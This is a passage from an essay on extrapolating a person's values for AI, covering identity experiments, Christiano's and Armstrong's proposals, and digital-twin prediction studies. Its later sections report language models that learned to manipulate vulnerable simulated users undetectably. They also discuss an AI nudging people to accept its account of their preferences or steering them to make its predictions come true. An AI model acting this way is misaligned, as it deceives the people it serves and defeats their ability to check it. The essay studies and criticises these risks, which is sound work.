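Small steps that a person approves of can take them far from their original values. Suppose an AI improves Fred in 100 steps, and each step keeps 99 per cent of what remains of his original values. Suppose the Fred at each step approves of anyone who shares at least 95 per cent of his own values.

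| Step | Original values left | Does the previous Fred approve? | Would the original Fred approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 94% | Yes | No |
| 69 | just under 50% | Yes | No |
| 100 | 37% | Yes | No |

The final figure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.366. The process has 100 approvals, but the original Fred never approves the final result. He would have stopped at the sixth step. In Parfit's terms, the last Fred is fully continuous with the first but only weakly connected to him.

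Even if Fred approves each step, the original Fred might not approve of the final result, because each version can be similar enough to the one before it while the last is very different from the first. The Fred who approves the last step has also already lost nearly two thirds of the values by which the original Fred would have judged it.

Parfit described a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo. It is hard to believe that any single cell makes the difference between Parfit and someone else, yet the woman at the end of the series clearly isn't him. Whoever plans the small steps also has power over the result. If each version of Fred would accept any of several next steps, the planner could choose steps that lead to the monastery or to the casino, with Fred's consent every time.

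A defender can question the arithmetic. Fred's values might change less with each step of reflection. If the first step replaces 1 per cent of them, the second half a per cent, the third a quarter of a per cent and so on, he keeps about 98 per cent however many steps he takes. He might also keep a few central commitments throughout. If 30 per cent of his values never change and the others erode as in the table, he ends with about 56 per cent of his original values. The figures also count every lost value as a loss, though Fred would be glad to lose his hatred of Steve. Nobody knows which of these patterns real reflection would follow.

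The AI could also consult the original Fred at regular intervals and let him stop the process. This would work well while he could still understand what he was judging. Later, he might reject a change only because he couldn't follow the reasons for it. In that case, the process would never take him beyond what he can already appreciate.

The defender's best reply may be that Fred can approve the process in advance without knowing where it leads, much as people do when they go to university or, in Paul's example, have a first child. But Fred can sensibly give the final Fred this authority only if he knows the risks, so someone should tell him about the 37 per cent before he agrees.

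### How people judge who is still the same

Many philosophers since John Locke have based personal identity on memory, and some experiments suggest that ordinary people do too. *The moral self and moral duties* describes an experiment in which Nichols and Bruno asked participants about a man called Jim, whose brain doctors transplant into another body. Participants judged that the patient was still Jim if his memories survived, but not if the doctors had erased them.

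Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that morality matters more than memory when people judge whether someone is still the same person. They asked participants about a man who receives a brain transplant. In some versions he lost his memories or his ability to recognize objects, and in another he lost his moral conscience. Participants were least willing to say he was still the same person when he had lost his conscience. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* treats this result as a challenge to theories of psychological continuity, which don't give moral traits any special role.

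In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols studied real changes in people by surveying 248 relatives of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages social and moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person. Changes in moral traits predicted this feeling best, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Relatives who had this feeling also reported worse relationships with the patient.

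Most of these moral changes were for the worse, so the studies couldn't show whether an equally large improvement would have the same effect. Kevin Tobia tested this in 2015 with stories based on Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. In one version, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man becomes kind. People were more inclined to say that he was no longer the same person when he became cruel, though the change was equally large in both stories.

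George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found a similar asymmetry in 2014 when they asked about people's "true self". Participants tended to say that someone's true self had emerged if the person started to behave better, but were less likely to say so if the person started to behave worse. What they counted as better depended on their own values. One story was about Mark, who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to regard the attraction as part of his true self.

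These answers may therefore measure approval rather than identity. The phrase "the same person" is ambiguous. *Withering Minds* quotes Parfit's comparison with a white billiard ball painted red, which is still the same ball but no longer the same as it was. People who say that a man is no longer the same person after an accident usually mean that his character has changed. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* argues that this is also the more relevant sense when patients talk of "becoming a different person" after treatment with brain electrodes. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by asking whether the cruel Phineas still owns his house and owes his debts. If participants said yes, they would seem to believe that he survived the accident and became someone they dislike.

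Alternatively, people may sincerely believe that everyone is good at heart, so that becoming kind reveals who someone really is and becoming cruel hides it. They would then be describing what people are like, not just expressing approval. But the disagreement over Mark suggests that people judge what someone is like at heart partly by their own values.

The same thing would probably happen if an AI asked a panel of people which Fred is the real one, the man who plans to murder Steve or the man who is horrified by the plan. Most panels would pick the second, because most people think murder is wrong. A family with a long-standing feud against Steve might pick the first, even though they knew the same facts about Fred's memories, body and history.

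## Whether a prediction of someone's extrapolated wishes can be checked

If people use their own values to help decide which Fred is the real one, their agreement is poor evidence that an AI has extrapolated him correctly. We usually check a prediction by waiting. If the AI predicts that Fred will be tired of monastery food by March, he can enter the monastery in January and find out. But we can't wait to see what Fred would want after learning every relevant fact and thinking for a thousand years.

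The AI could misjudge what an extrapolation procedure would produce. It could also predict the result perfectly when the procedure has little to do with what Fred wants. Some theorists have tried to define the procedure exactly, so that the AI's prediction at least has a definite right answer.

### A simulated person with unlimited time

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things.

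The procedure uses data about the brain of one person, Fred, to define a mathematical model of him. It then connects the model to an imaginary computer with unlimited power. *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* explains that the modelled Fred could use this computer to build himself a pleasant place to work, create copies of himself or other people for company, and study simulated societies. When he is ready, he outputs a number, and the AI's only goal is to make that number as high as possible. He can make the number depend on what the AI does in the real world, so he controls what the AI aims for.

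Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it after idealized reflection. An AI can act on its best estimate of that judgement without running the reflection itself. Suppose it thinks that Fred, after such reflection, would have a 90 per cent chance of rating a new hospital at 80 and a 10 per cent chance of rating it at 20. The hospital's expected value is 74. An observatory with an even chance of being rated 100 or 10 has an expected value of 55, so the AI builds the hospital.

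Christiano specifies the person (Fred), the model of his brain, the computer and the way to read the output. He leaves the simulated Fred to decide what to learn and in what order, whose company to keep, and how clever to become. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that this proposal formalizes handing the work to simulated people without specifying how they should do it.

The parts he does fix may also affect the answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) points out that hungry people tend to be less charitable and to think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people sympathize with others. Somebody also has to decide how long to let the model think, and few people have any intuition about that.

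Commenters on *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that someone shut away for a century to answer a moral question might answer out of spite, or put the question off forever and enjoy himself. The reply was that he could make himself comfortable and find company, but it conceded that someone who realized he was hypothetical might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter feared that if the person were selfish, his simulated self would direct the AI to serve the simulation instead of the actual person.

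*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but very hard to compute. Mathematicians can estimate that number well with a formula they have tested on smaller cases. They have also proved that the formula's percentage error shrinks as the numbers grow. One could similarly test an AI's predictions of what Fred would think after another week, but there is no proof that an AI that does this well will also predict what he would think in the thousandth year.

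A definition can also be exact but useless. In the same discussion, a critic imagined replacing the brain data with a code that only an enormous search could break. The definition would still pick out the same answer, but an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't use the definition to work out even that Fred opposes torture. Someone replied that the AI could borrow people's ordinary understanding of each other, or ask them. That seems right, but the AI would then rely on human judgement to interpret the definition. Christiano did not think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, and said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values.

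### Adding up small preferences

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has proposed a scheme that stays much closer to the person as they are now. Since behaviour alone can't reveal values, he looks for preferences in people's thoughts. When Fred pictures a storm at sea and is glad to be ashore, he is comparing two situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. He accepts that the designer is choosing to assume that such thoughts are Fred's preferences.

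Fred has only a few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI also estimates how he would answer many short hypothetical questions. The questions must not put him in an unusual state of mind or set off a long chain of reasoning, because a long conversation could create preferences he didn't have before. The AI weights each preference by how strongly Fred feels it, and gives less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations Fred has never imagined, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Fred's preferences about his own preferences raise or lower the weights of the others, though a vague wish to be consistent need not outweigh his love for a particular person.

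Suppose Fred gives adventure a weight of 4 and family a weight of 3. A life at sea scores 10 for adventure and 1 for family, and a house near his grandchildren scores 2 and 9. The sea comes out ahead, 43 to 35. But Fred also wishes he cared more about his family. If this wish raises the weight of family by a quarter, the sea is still ahead, 43.75 to 41.75. If it raises the weight by half, the house is ahead, 48.5 to 44.5. Fred's wish doesn't include a percentage, so which life comes out ahead depends on the designer's rule for converting the wish into one.

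*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the scheme to a simple agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine them. Armstrong hopes the details won't matter much. Different rules might give different rankings, but a strong general preference, such as not wanting everyone to die, should keep any reasonable total from favoring disaster.

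The scheme fixes the date, the kind of thought that counts as a preference, and a starting rule for combining preferences, but it allows the person very little reflection. Its individual predictions are therefore easier to check than those in Christiano's scheme, since researchers can put some of the short questions to the actual Fred and compare his answers with the AI's predictions. They can't check the combined result this way because, as Carlsmith argued about idealization in general, Fred has no separate set of true preferences to compare it with.

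### Predicting what people already think

Both procedures need an accurate model of the actual person, and researchers have begun to test such models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said and asked it to answer as that person. The table shows results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. These results come from a revised version of the paper, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column divides each figure by 79.5, the percentage of participants' own answers that stayed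 the same after two weeks.

| Source of the predicted answer | Answers that matched (%) | Relative to people's own consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 | 44 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 | 75 |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4 | 76 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8 | 92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

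The last column makes every method look good. Even someone who knew nothing about Fred would score 75 per cent by always giving the most popular answer. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was also relative to people's own consistency. Still, the interview and surveys clearly helped, closing about two thirds of the gap between the most popular answer and the person's own consistency.

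The interview and surveys did not help the model predict choices in economic games played for real money. Its average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. When people's own choices on playing again were used as the prediction, the error was 0.21. In all versions, the simulated players tried to maximize their earnings more than the real players did. This error is a particular problem for extrapolation, because a model that makes Fred too rational could be mistaken for a model of Fred with better reasoning.

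A harder test gave less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a model of each person, a "digital twin", from that person's answers to over 500 questions. They then gave 1,784 of these people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's on the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

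On average, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly different. A model told nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were better at telling people apart, but their answers correlated with people's own at only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models.

Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They compared one person's answers to many questions with the model's answers. A model can do well on this measure by predicting the typical answer to each question, since nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and tested whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. Their measure is more relevant to extrapolation, which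 needs to capture what is particular to Fred. But the two studies also used different questions and personal data, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Predicting people after they learn something

Even a perfect copy of Fred's present opinions would not show what he would want if he knew more. The closest available test is to predict how he will answer after some experience, keep the prediction from him, and ask him once he has had the experience. The ethics classes and deliberative polls described earlier would be good settings for this.

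Researchers have come close to checking such predictions by predicting the results of experiments in which people read or hear something new. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. Park and colleagues found that their simulated people reacted more strongly to experiments than real people did. Using the interviews and surveys reduced this exaggeration by a little under half. An extrapolation based on such a model would overstate how much Fred would change.

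Predicting an average effect is also much easier than predicting how one person's view will change. In America in One Room, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave roughly halved. If nobody had moved the other way, about half the supporters would have changed their minds. Even a forecaster who knew the exact figures in advance could then have done little better than chance at predicting whether a particular supporter would be one of them.

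The test also needs a comparison group. In the General Social Survey, about a fifth of people's answers changed within two weeks without any intervention by the researchers. If Fred gives a new answer after a weekend of discussion, he may have learned something or just answered differently. Researchers would need to know how often similar people change their answers without the discussion, and to check that the AI does better than predicting that everyone will repeat their earlier answer.

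A longer test could use old records. An AI could read what a sixty-year-old wrote at twenty and predict what they want now, and researchers could then ask them. The AI would have to make the prediction without knowing anything that happened in between, which is hard to guarantee with a model trained on recent text. The person also may not have grown wiser with age. An accurate prediction could include every prejudice they have picked up, and so fail to show what they would want with more knowledge and better reasoning.

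These tests can only cover changes that people can actually undergo. Researchers can give Fred a briefing, a weekend of discussion or a year of study, but they can't make his brain ten times as powerful and then ask what he thinks of observatories. Success on the short tests would make it more reasonable to trust slightly longer extrapolations. Failure would be more informative, because if an AI can't predict what Fred will want after a weekend, there is no reason to trust its prediction of what he would want after a thousand years.

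### When the prediction changes the person

A system that predicts Fred's later wishes may also influence them. Suppose he has a 60 per cent chance of choosing medicine if the AI leaves him alone, but a 95 per cent chance of choosing the monastery if it spends a year praising the monastery. A system rewarded for accurate predictions does better by predicting the monastery and praising it. Even an honest system could influence Fred by telling him its prediction, since he may enter the monastery because an impressive machine predicted he would want to.

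Micah Carroll and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change over time and the AI's actions can affect how they change. They argue that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for changing people in ways those people wouldn't want.

The difficulty is deciding which of a person's preferences to use when judging an AI's influence on him. Suppose Fred now rates life as a doctor at 8 and life as a monk at 4, but would rate life as a monk at 10 if the AI persuaded him. The AI should not persuade him if we use his present preferences, but should if we use his final ones, since 10 is higher than 8. Always using his present preferences would stop the AI from helping him outgrow any of them, while always using his final preferences would reward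 it for making him easy to please. The AI could instead use the preferences he would develop without its influence, but these might come from bad company and television.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the AI's goal and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. A defender of extrapolation could propose the fully informed Fred as the judge, but that would work only if the AI could find out what that Fred would want without first influencing the Fred it studied.

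In a later paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Someone who read a few typical conversations would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

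Armstrong's short questions are partly meant to prevent this, and he also wants the AI to have no incentive to influence the answers it collects. But he suggests that once an AI has a safe account of what someone wants, it might be right to nudge the person subtly towards accepting it, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them their true preferences. This would ruin the most obvious check, which is to ask the person whether the account is right. If the AI nudges Fred until he agrees with its account of him, his agreement is not evidence that the account is correct.

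### Stopping instead of guessing

Yudkowsky proposed that the system stop rather than guess when spread and muddle are high. Suppose an AI models Fred along 100 different routes. He rejects the casino in 97 of them, but prefers medicine in 52 and the monastery in 48. The AI could warn him about the casino and leave the other choice to him. It would also have a reason not to interfere if the modelled Freds complained whichever option they got.

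This rule depends on the AI estimating spread correctly. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. Their finding concerns variation between different people, not between one person's possible futures, but a model that makes people too alike might also make Fred's futures too alike. The AI would then continue when it should have stopped. Running the same model 100 times doesn't solve this, since every run may contain the same mistake.

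Stopping can also do harm. Ernesto lost his arm because the rescuer waited, and an AI that stopped to think about his muddled wishes would have had the same effect. The rule works best when waiting does little harm and the person can decide for himself.

### Looking at the answer

Someone could inspect the result before the AI acts on it. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in an extrapolation of their own wishes, and cancelled it. If they had refused on principle to look, a programming error might have destroyed the world. Inspection catches errors, but it also tempts people to override any answer they dislike, and extrapolation is only useful if it can sometimes give such answers.

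Arbital suggests letting one person look at what the procedure produces and answer only yes or no, with no other information reaching the programmers. This makes it harder for them to adjust the procedure until it agrees with them. Suppose a worthless procedure has a 20 per cent chance of producing something that person likes. If the programmers can change it and try again, the chance of at least one approval in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. Approval would therefore be much better evidence if it came on the first attempt than on the tenth.

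When the extrapolation is only about Fred's own life, he is the natural person to check it. But if a result is far from how he thinks now, his horror at it might show only that he didn't understand it. He could still reject results that would kill him or lock him up for life, and accept that this will occasionally make him miss something he would have learned to love.

### Critics who would aim at something else

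Some recent critics would give AI a target that is easier to check. In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan propose that AI aim for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Researchers can measure accuracy with forecasting scores and test honesty by comparing a system's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Neither test requires knowing what an imaginary person would want. Kazeev and Phan accept that it is better to ask people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false than to rely on their immediate reactions. But people would still answer from their other beliefs, and accuracy would still depend on their preferences rather than the facts.

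A defender of extrapolation could accept all these limits and still point out that competence has to serve some goal. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, because survival is what the owner wants. When the goal is in dispute, they treat the choice as a legitimate matter of values. Fred's choice between medicine and the monastery is of this kind, and a system that excelled at getting him into either would not help him choose. Kazeev and Phan also defend their limits by saying that people aspire to them when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is itself a short extrapolation.

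Their honesty rule would improve most extrapolation schemes. They observe that a system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies, and they forbid such lies however good the results. An AI that followed this rule could not deceive Fred into a life he would later be grateful for. It could still mislead him through what it chose to emphasize, because they allow it as much freedom over framing as an honest doctor has.

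Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI should try to match one person's preferences, since these change over time and differ between situations. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Anyone can check today whether an assistant explained the risks and accepted a refusal. But a good assistant still has to extrapolate a little. If someone asks for the orange juice without knowing that it is poisoned, a good assistant would not simply pour it.

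Kazeev and Phan object that the people who negotiate these standards may themselves be ignorant or cruel. A defender could reply that the negotiators should agree on what they would accept if they knew more, but that would again have to be predicted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach has the advantage when the extrapolation is long. If an assistant predicted that an extrapolated Fred would want an observatory, it could tell Fred and explain why, but few people would agree to a standard that let it spend his inheritance on one.
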